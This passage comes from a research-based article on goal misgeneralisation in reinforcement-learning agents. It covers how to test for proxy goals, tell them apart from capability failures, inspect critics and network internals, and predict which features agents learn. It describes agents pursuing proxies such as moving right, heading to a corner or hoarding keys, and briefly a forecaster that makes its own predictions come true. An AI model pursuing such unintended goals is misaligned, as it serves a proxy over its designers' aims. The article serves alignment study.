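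Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove the difference. Their mazes are always 5 by 5 squares, which keeps both objects visible. The mazes have no dead ends, so neither object can block the way to the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, because the original yellow line and yellow gem had slightly different shades and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. Training took about 40 minutes per agent instead of the 40 hours they report for the original game, so they could train many agents.

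Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. They trace much of this variation to the colour channel through which each agent had learned to detect the goal.

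Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in a different set of mazes, each 8 by 8 squares. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape usually influenced the single-goal agents' choices more than colour did, so the 2022 result does not support a general rule that agents follow colour.

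Testing so many pairs also let Brown and Young check whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another, which a test with a single pair, such as the gem and the red line, cannot show. They gave each object a score, as chess rating systems do for players, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent reaches one object before the other. Scores calculated from three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. An agent that wandered into objects at random would not produce such a consistent ranking.

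### Checking that the skill survives

A tester who sees a low return still has to rule out a capability failure, and the right measure of capability differs between games. In the small mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of skill. They instead measured episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

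By this measure, most agents kept their skills when the line was red or green, but some lost them when it was blue. Changing only the line's colour therefore produced a capability failure in those agents and a difference in preference in others. A single average can also mislead, because an agent that solves more than half of the mazes normally but gets stuck in the rest could have a mean episode length of 200 steps and a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw such agents, but a tester who records both figures will notice them.

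Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal check, which compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. On the first, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. On the second, it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule that reacts to what it observes without pursuing anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible reward functions or devices:

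p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

The weight η is how plausible each reward function or device was before the test. By this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if its return in the test is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than the second.

They tried the check on a 20 by 20 grid, with paths generated by simple rules instead of by a trained network. One set of paths led straight to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. Another set imitated a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The method separated the two failures correctly, giving the first set a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent and the second a probability of only 0.07.

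The check is difficult to use outside such small examples. A tester has to list the possible reward functions and weight them in advance, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They did not apply the check to the agents in the four games, where a tester has to rely on more direct signs of skill, such as avoiding enemies in CoinRun or taking short routes through a maze.

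### What to record for each kind of proxy

Langosco and colleagues distinguish four kinds of proxy. The coin agent learned a *direction*, moving right, and the cheese agent learned a *location*, the top right corner. For the agent trained on yellow lines, the goal had an *ambiguous appearance*, because both colour and shape identified it during training. The keys agent learned an *instrumental goal*, collecting keys.

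An agent that always moves right also ends up at the right-hand end of the level, so it can be hard to tell whether it learned to move in that direction or to reach that location. To distinguish the two, the tester needs a level that continues past the usual end. Langosco and colleagues made one by letting the coin agent pass through the end wall.

In the keys game, the tester needs a record of the agent's route, because the outcome of a level doesn't show when the agent took each key or whether it could have opened a box instead. For example, in a level with 4 keys and 2 boxes, two agents may both take all the keys and open both boxes. One may have picked up the two surplus keys because they lay on its route, while the other crossed the maze for them when it could have opened a nearby box.

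| Kind of proxy | Test levels | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (moving right) | The coin at random places, and some levels that continue past the usual end | Coin taken, end reached without it, or neither; how often the agent would touch an invisible coin |
| Location (the top right corner) | The same walls and start, with the cheese in many places | Cheese, corner or neither; the distance to the cheese from the point where the routes part |
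| Ambiguous appearance (colour or shape) | Two objects, each sharing one feature with the training goal | The object reached first, or neither; whether both are visible in the image the agent receives; accidental contact |
| Instrumental goal (collecting keys) | More keys than boxes | The step at which the agent takes each key and opens each box; surplus keys; boxes left closed; return as a share of the best possible |

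Accidental contact also affects tests with two visible objects. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore consider an agent to fully prefer an object if it reaches that object first in 80% of trials. A tester who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that this agent was undecided.

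The number of agents matters as well as the number of levels, because testing on more levels only measures the same agent more precisely. Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, and rely on having many similar sequences to make up for the lack of repeats. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and found one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a tester who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of finding none, and would need to train roughly 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

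## Finding out what the agent is pursuing

An agent that keeps its skills but earns a low return in distinguishing levels is not pursuing the intended goal. The test does not show what the agent pursues instead, because several goals usually fit the same behaviour. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by running further tests or examining the agent's network.

### The wall or the right-hand side

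To find out whether the coin agent was seeking the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through. The coin agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This result suggests that the agent probably does so more than 97% of the time.

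One reservation is that the agent never had to learn to stop, because training episodes ended when it touched the coin beside the wall. An agent that had learned to approach the wall might therefore run through it. But the wall would then be behind the agent, which would have no reason to continue to the right.

### What the critic learned

The actor chooses the agent's actions, and the critic estimates the agent's return. They share the layers that process the image, and each then has its own layers. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training but do not affect the agent's actions after training.

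Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the coin levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. Apparently, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

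They also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. By this measure, the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin may have had some influence. The results are hard to interpret because dangerous objects such as saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. The two also have different tasks, which may help explain the mismatch. The critic has to judge how close the agent is to its reward. At a discount factor of 0.999, a position 100 steps from the coin is worth about 10% less than one beside it, and the risk of dying on the way reduces its value further. The wall is a large and reliable sign that the coin is near. The actor only has to choose the next action, and in training it could usually do well by moving right, whether or not the wall was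 in view.

The critic is therefore an unreliable guide to the agent's goal. Anyone who relied on it here would have expected the agent to stay at the wall and would have been wrong all 114 times. In the keys game, a researcher could add a surplus key to an image and check whether the critic's estimate rises. A rise would suggest that the critic assigns value to surplus keys, but the actor might still not collect them.

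### Agents and devices

So far the question has been which goal the agent has. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system at all. Langosco and colleagues base their formal check on the method from that paper.

They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some systems by their mechanics and others by their goals. Physics explains a falling stone better than a goal does, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple explanations.

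The method turns this comparison into a calculation:

1. List the possible devices, which are fixed rules for reacting to surroundings. In the 2018 experiments, a rule chooses one of four moves from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules.
2. List the possible goals, here four coloured balloons, and work out the best moves towards each from every square.
3. Calculate how probable the observed path is under each device and each goal, allowing for mistakes.
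4. Average over the devices and over the goals, give the two explanations equal odds at the start, and apply Bayes' rule.

For a path τ, possible reward functions R and possible devices d, with prior weights η, the result is

P(agent | τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R) / [Σ η(R) p(τ | R) + Σ η(d) p(τ | d)]

The two sums in the denominator are the agent mixture and the device mixture.

Suppose a system moves right ten times along an empty corridor towards the red balloon, and the other balloons lie elsewhere. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, an agent seeking the red balloon has a 1 in 11 chance of making ten correct moves. Red is one of four possible goals, so the agent mixture is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 0.0227. The device mixture is lower, at 0.0035, because a device is no more likely beforehand to move right in an empty cell than to make any of the other three moves. The probability that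 the system is an agent is therefore 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 87%.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on several hand-made paths. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured the device explanation by more than 100 million to one, and following the walls also favoured it. A direct route to the magenta balloon favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. A 66-step route to the blue balloon still favoured the agent explanation, although 36 steps would have been enough. When the system headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the path favoured the agent explanation only if the calculation allowed for changes of goal. Allowing for them matters for an agent such as the cheese-seeking mouse, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

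Langosco and colleagues treated every accessible square in their own grid as a possible goal. The table gives the negative logarithms of the two mixtures, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent mixture, −log p | Device mixture, −log p | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: goes to the fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation: goes to the old goal after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
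| Capability failure: moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The robust policy and the misgeneralising one get the same probability, so a tester also needs the return to tell them apart. The tester can find out which goal an agent is pursuing by comparing η(R) p(τ | R) across the reward functions. One path may fit a goal at any square along a line, but paths from different starting points should soon single out the old goal.

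The answer depends on what the tester puts on the two lists. Moving right and jumping over obstacles is a way of reacting to surroundings, so the coin agent might count as a device if the list of devices is rich enough. The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation would then not meet the formal definition.

The calculation also grows quickly with the size of the environment. In a 13 by 13 maze with 10 keys and 3 boxes, the best next move depends on the agent's position and on which of the 13 objects remain. There are up to 169 × 2¹³ such situations, or about 1.4 million. The tester has to find the best moves again for every possible goal and every level.

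Training a network on each reward function and recording the paths it takes would give a more realistic p(τ | R), but Langosco and colleagues consider this intractable. At 30 hours per run, training just one agent for each of 400 goals would take 12,000 hours on a graphics processor.

### What behaviour leaves open

More observation doesn't always reveal what an agent is pursuing. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an observer can be unable to tell what an agent will do outside training, even if the agent accurately predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always chooses what it believes is best.

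Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Under one model of the disease, A would work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%. Under another, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Both models fit the training data, so the observer can't tell which one the AI has learned or which treatment it will choose.

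Bellot and colleagues also derive exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision. Roughly, ruling one out is easier when the new environment's circumstances were already common in training.

The proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent values and is uncertain only about its beliefs. With the keys agent, the observer is uncertain about both. If the agent leaves a box closed, it may care more about keys, or it may have mistaken the keys in its inventory display for keys in the maze. A tester can build a level that distinguishes the two, but the theorem still applies to every untested situation.

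### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the cheese-seeking mouse's network. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. About halfway through, its activations (the numbers it computes from a given image) form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese.

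Such a match doesn't show that the network uses the channels to choose its route, so the researchers replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. They then checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

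Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of the network's 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

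Another intervention used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make it less likely to.

These results are good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it. But reaching the cheese is the intended goal, and the corner is the proxy. Mini and colleagues did not identify channels that represent the corner, and they could strengthen the agent's tendency to go there but not remove it. Their study therefore explains how the agent reaches the cheese better than it explains why the agent sometimes goes to the corner instead.

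### Reading a network's beliefs

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid described in text. In one variant of the task, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

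The probes predicted the contents of each square, giving an approximate map of the grid as the model represented it. The best type of probe was right for about 70% of squares. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even in the largest grids.

Such a map can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, some of the agreement must be due to chance, since the model had only four possible moves and more than one could be correct.

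The probes found information about the grid, but not a place where changing that information would redirect the model. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, did not change the model's behaviour. The model's moves changed only when the activations were replaced in every layer at once, and only at certain positions.

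### Policies that a person can read

Some researchers avoid the problem by training a policy that is readable from the start. A *decision tree* chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to what the agent observes. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method for training such a tree directly with PPO.

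A more common approach is to train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In a pendulum swing-up task, the network scored −191, where higher is better. Two trees fitted to it scored −1,251 and −854, while SYMPOL's tree scored −323. Someone who studied either fitted tree to learn the network's goal would be studying a much worse policy.

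*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a SYMPOL tree trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree solved the task, but none of its rules involved looking for the goal. In effect, the agent kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. As one would expect from these rules, it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new tree, trained with random positions, included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

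Marton presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but it is closer to a capability failure because an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill. Orseau and colleagues' method also classifies wall-following as the behaviour of a device. The tree is still useful because it revealed the problem before anyone ran the agent in a new level.

A readable policy for the keys game would show whether the agent's decision to go to another key depends on how many keys it has or how many boxes are left. If it depends on neither, the agent will collect surplus keys. But Langosco and colleagues' agent receives the game as an image, and Marton notes that the method has difficulty with images and text.

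### What "the agent wants keys" means

Researchers disagree about whether a statement such as "the agent wants keys" describes the agent's behaviour or something inside its network. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cautiously describes policies that act "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", in keeping with the intentional stance. Mini and colleagues look for goals inside the network because a system may appear to share its designer's goal in every test and still pursue a different one later.

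Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach measures goals objectively. They object to the behavioural approach partly because some environments can't reveal a goal. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They also point out that a goal can be more or less specific. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat.

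The description "it goes to anything that looks like a key" predicts that the keys agent will chase the pictures of keys in its inventory display, whereas "it wants keys" does not, because the agent already has those keys. A tester can therefore compare the two descriptions by observing the agent's behaviour, without deciding what it really wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the internal approach, arguing that different networks can pursue the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

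This is weak evidence against studies such as Mini and colleagues'. The small networks classified points and did not navigate, and the probe read their weights instead of their activations. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the probe may have been unsuited to the task. Still, by their argument, channels found in one maze network may have no counterpart in another, so researchers may have to repeat the search for each network.

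A description of the agent's behaviour is enough to classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation. Knowledge of the network's internals is most useful for predicting behaviour in untested levels, and it is more reliable if researchers have shown that changing the representation changes what the agent does.

### Goals without an internal search

Goal misgeneralisation does not require mesa-optimisation, the internal search that Barnett hoped to produce with the keys game. An agent that always steps towards the nearest key, and towards the nearest box once no keys are left, never compares plans, but in a level with surplus keys it will still collect all of them before it looks for a box. Orseau and colleagues give the more impressive example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network plays at a high level even without the program's usual search through future moves,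 yet the simplest description of the network is still that it wants to win.

Mesa-optimisation does not always lead to goal misgeneralisation, since the network's search may serve the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues note that such a network could still be a problem if it pursued the right goal by unwanted means, as a forecasting system would if it made its own predictions come true. A mesa-optimiser might also behave badly in its training conditions, but their definition of goal misgeneralisation covers only behaviour in new conditions. They add that if "mesa-optimisation" is defined broadly enough, goal misgeneralisation may be the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimisation.

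Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict a language model's next ten moves from its activations before it began to reason in writing. The best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This suggests that the activations contain some information about later moves, although a probe could also beat random guessing by learning that routes often continue in a straight line. Even if the model planned these moves, the result does not show that it searched for a route by comparing alternatives.

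A researcher could test the keys agent on a level where going to the nearest key first leads to a long detour. An agent that searches through possible routes should avoid the detour, while one that always goes to the nearest key should take it. But avoiding the detour would not prove that the agent searches, because training on 100,000 levels might also have taught it a better rule for such layouts.

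## Predicting which feature an agent will learn to pursue

When several goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give the agent more frequent feedback. Later experiments suggest that the outcome also depends on how clearly the network can detect a feature and what it has already learned.

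### Shortcuts in games and images

Three months after Barnett proposed the keys game, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, December 2019) described agents that rely on parts of the image unrelated to how the game works. One agent played Sonic the Hedgehog and earned reward for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected its decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses, and background objects such as clouds, which scroll backwards as the character advances.

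An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward in training. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, mean reward in unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. A designer could not cover the keys in the same way, because the agent needs to see them.

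Song and colleagues also give a simple mathematical case. Suppose an observation contains the same information twice, in one encoding that is the same in every level and another that changes between levels. A linear policy can put a weight of α on the stable copy and 1 − α on the unstable one. In a single training level, every value of α produces the same actions and so earns the same reward. They prove that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, leaves some weight on the unstable copy.

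Larger networks often generalised better in these experiments, although they might be expected to do worse because they can memorise more. Adding layers or widening them reduced the gap between training and test performance in the linear problem, and larger networks also did better in CoinRun. In one memorisation test, the smallest of three image networks could memorise 30 levels, while the largest could not memorise two.

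*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brings together similar failures in image classifiers and other systems. It defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on data resembling the training data but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows on grass but not on a beach because it has learned to identify them by the grass.

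A small experiment shows how a network's design affects which rule it learns. In the training images, stars appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate them: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network in which every unit receives the whole image learned the location rule, and did no better than guessing when the objects moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, could not have learned that rule.

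Geirhos and colleagues name four influences on which solution a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. The usual loss function for classifiers, for instance, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple feature that works. They add that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because the additional data usually contains the same misleading correlation.

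### Simplicity

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), argues informally that training might favour simple goals because they constrain fewer of a network's parameters, so more combinations of parameter values produce them. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions while fixing two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to reach the surface.

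The post applies this idea to a game much like the keys game. An agent earns reward for collecting apples. It can also collect shields, which each destroy one attacking monster. In short training episodes with five monsters, shields are nearly always useful. In a longer test, the agent keeps collecting them after all the monsters are gone. "Collect shields and apples" and "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters" both work in training, but the first is a simpler goal. The post reports no experiments testing this explanation, and one commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the number of solutions.

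Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turn the idea into a formula. They study an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. After n episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

F ≈ nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the parameters perform almost equally well. Regret is multiplied by n and complexity only by log n, so a simple policy can win early and lose later. If policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has less regret, the learner switches when

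n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂)

In the earlier worked example with 2 keys and 4 boxes, taking the keys first reduces the return by 0.125 at a discount factor of 0.9 and by 0.002 at 0.999. If the keys-first policy were simpler by 10 units of λ, an invented figure, the learner would switch to the alternating policy after about 500 episodes at 0.9 and about 55,000 at 0.999. The absolute numbers mean little, but the comparison shows that a simple proxy could persist for much longer when its penalty in training is small. In the coin game, running to the end does not reduce the return in training, so the formula predicts that the learner never switches.

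The proof concerns the idealised learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training is unknown. Elliott and colleagues therefore tested the general prediction in an open 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each drop in regret came with a sharp rise in the estimated complexity.

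This supports both the preference for simplicity and the commenter's point about order. An agent whose training ended early would have kept the corner habit, even though its training episodes gave it ample reason to drop the habit. However, the complexity estimate slowly fell in the last stage while the agent's behaviour hardly changed, so the estimate depends on how the network encodes a policy as well as on what the policy does.

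### How soon the proxy gives a signal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the keys agent may have learned its proxy partly because collecting keys is "less sparse" than opening boxes. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

In the keys game, collecting keys and opening boxes differ mainly in timing. Each opened box uses up a key, so the agent has always collected at least as many keys as it has opened boxes. In a level with 3 keys and 10 boxes, a competent agent usually collects three keys and opens three boxes, with each key collected before the box it opens. Collecting a key brings no reward of its own, so any signal from it has to come through the critic's estimate of future return.

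Suppose that one key is left, boxes are plentiful, and the agent finds the key half the time. Without discounting, the critic should estimate a return of 0.5 before the agent finds the key and almost 1 afterwards. Opening a box then yields little more than the critic already predicted, so PPO mostly reinforces finding the key. When keys are plentiful and boxes scarce, the estimate rises most when the agent finds a box. If this account is right, reversing the ratio in training would shift the agent's attention to boxes, but the account has not been checked against the critic of a trained keys agent.

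### How visible the feature is

The yellow-line maze shows that a feature people can easily see may be hard for a network to detect. Shrinking the original image hid the line far more often than the gem, but even after Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference, their agents varied in whether they followed colour or shape. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in total and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

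The network receives an image as three grids of brightness values, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent comes to depend on one channel more or less arbitrarily.

An agent that depends on the green channel can hardly see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, the same agent can see both objects and tends to choose the line. An agent that depends on the red channel sees the gem but not the green line, so it goes to the gem. An apparent preference for colour may therefore be partly an inability to see the other object.

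To check this, they trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that chose the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. With the original textured backgrounds, far more agents had favoured the gem over a red line than over a green one, but on black backgrounds the two results were much closer. The textures were irrelevant to the task but seem to have influenced which channel the agents used.

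The explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when they gave these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, which the researchers could not explain.

### What the agent learned earlier

Brown and Young examined the effects of visibility and training history together. Their training goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then produced 96 more by training copies of each agent on eight second goals. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. Another 190 trained with an unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298. Each of the 276 test environments paired two objects from a set that included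 a new colour and two new shapes.

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging its scores for all the objects with that feature. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents generally favoured shape over colour, but this varied with the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

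Early goals also survived later training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature, and the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, called *blocking*. After learning that a flash of light predicts food, an animal sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts it equally well.

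The scores correctly predicted the direction of 89.73% of held-out preferences, but Brown and Young had fitted the scores to each agent's own choices in other tests. The figure therefore does not show that anyone could have predicted those preferences from the agent's training.

### Calculating preferences from the training history

For that harder task, Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The object's value is

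v = φ · Sw

where S is a matrix that determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects others. All agents share the same S. The probability that an agent reaches its goal, if nothing else is in the maze, is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). In each stage without a distracting object, the simulation adjusts w step by step to increase

J = p + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

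The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, and it keeps p below 1. Brown and Young's fitted value of τ is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to 1/τ, or about 1.43, at which the agent reaches it 81% of the time. A second stage starts from the w that the first produced.

Raising the goal's value also raises the values of similar objects. If the goal's value rises by 1, the value of another object with features φ′ changes by

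k = (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The published parameters give these predictions for two agents, each choosing between an object with the goal's shape and one with its colour:

| Training goal | Test object | Value before training | k | Value after training | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 56% |
| Red cross | Red diamond | −1.76 | 0.29 | −0.94 | 12% |
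| Red diamond | Blue diamond | −1.57 | 0.42 | −0.24 | 29% |
| Red diamond | Red cross | −1.38 | 0.42 | −0.04 | 35% |

For example, training raises the red cross from −1.38 to 1.43, an increase of 2.82 before rounding. The blue cross rises by 0.63 times as much, or 1.76, to 0.57. In the remaining episodes the agent reaches neither object. The method predicts that the first agent will clearly prefer shape and the second will slightly prefer colour. Brown and Young observed preferences in the same directions.

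The same sums explain why an early goal interferes with a later one. After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of −0.04. If the red cross is the goal in a second stage, training has to add only 1.47 to that value, compared with 2.82 for a new agent, so the agent learns about half as much about crosses. The second stage doesn't specifically remove the value of diamonds, so much of it remains.

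Across all 298 agents, the method predicted the direction of 87.71% of clear preferences from the training history. When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%. They fitted the method to these same agents, but its error was only slightly larger on held-out agents. A version that used only the last training stage did clearly worse, at 77.28% on the first measure. A version that used both stages but ignored their order reached 87.10%, so the order seems to matter much less than the full list of goals.

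### Colour in one maze, shape in another

The agents in the yellow-line maze mostly followed colour, while Brown and Young's mostly followed shape. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including image resolution. In the original maze, visible objects often covered only one to four pixels, too few to show much shape. Brown and Young drew every square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels.

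The colours also differed. An agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and one that uses only green may not see a red line. In the tests with a green line, agents that could apparently see both objects in the same channel tended to choose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are therefore some evidence of a preference for shape, although the agents trained on red lines split evenly, which counts against a general preference.

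The particular shape matters too. Brown and Young's fitted feature strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond, so a strong colour can outweigh a weak shape even in their mazes. They did not test yellow objects or diagonal lines, and they used a different network, so the remaining disagreement could come from the objects, the image or the architecture. Separating these would require training both networks on the same objects.

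### What a designer can predict about keys and boxes

Simplicity and timing both favour the proxy, collecting keys, in the keys game. An agent that takes every key it can reach and opens boxes on the way doesn't need to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of boxes left, and learning to do so brings almost no extra reward while keys are scarce. A designer can therefore predict that the agent will tend to collect too many keys, especially when training penalises detours only slightly.

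Visibility is harder to judge. The keys and boxes in Langosco and colleagues' game look different, and keys also appear in the inventory display, but the published experiments do not show which object the network detects more easily. A designer could test this by swapping the two pictures and retraining. If the agent then collected fewer surplus keys, the pictures contributed to the original result. Elliott and colleagues' grid avoids the issue of colour because the network receives the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls in separate layers.

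An agent's training history can help predict which feature it will pursue. A designer might first reward the agent for picking up keys, to help it learn the game, and later reward it only for opening boxes. Brown and Young's results suggest that the agent would continue to value keys after the change. However, they studied goals that replaced one another, whereas the agent in this example would still need keys to open boxes.

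Their method would also need changes before it could predict how many surplus keys an agent collects, because it assigns each object a single value. The value of another key depends on how many keys the agent already holds and how many boxes remain. The random seed also makes prediction uncertain, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned different preferences from the same procedure. None of these studies trained hundreds of agents on the keys task while varying only the seed, so it is unknown how often the same training would produce an agent that stops collecting keys once it has enough.

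## Deciding whether the reward function or the generalisation is at fault

An agent that skilfully does the wrong thing may have learned the wrong goal from a sound reward function, or the reward function may be badly written and reward that behaviour. A designer can often tell which by comparing the return the agent received with the return it would have received by doing what the designer wanted.

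### Comparing the returns

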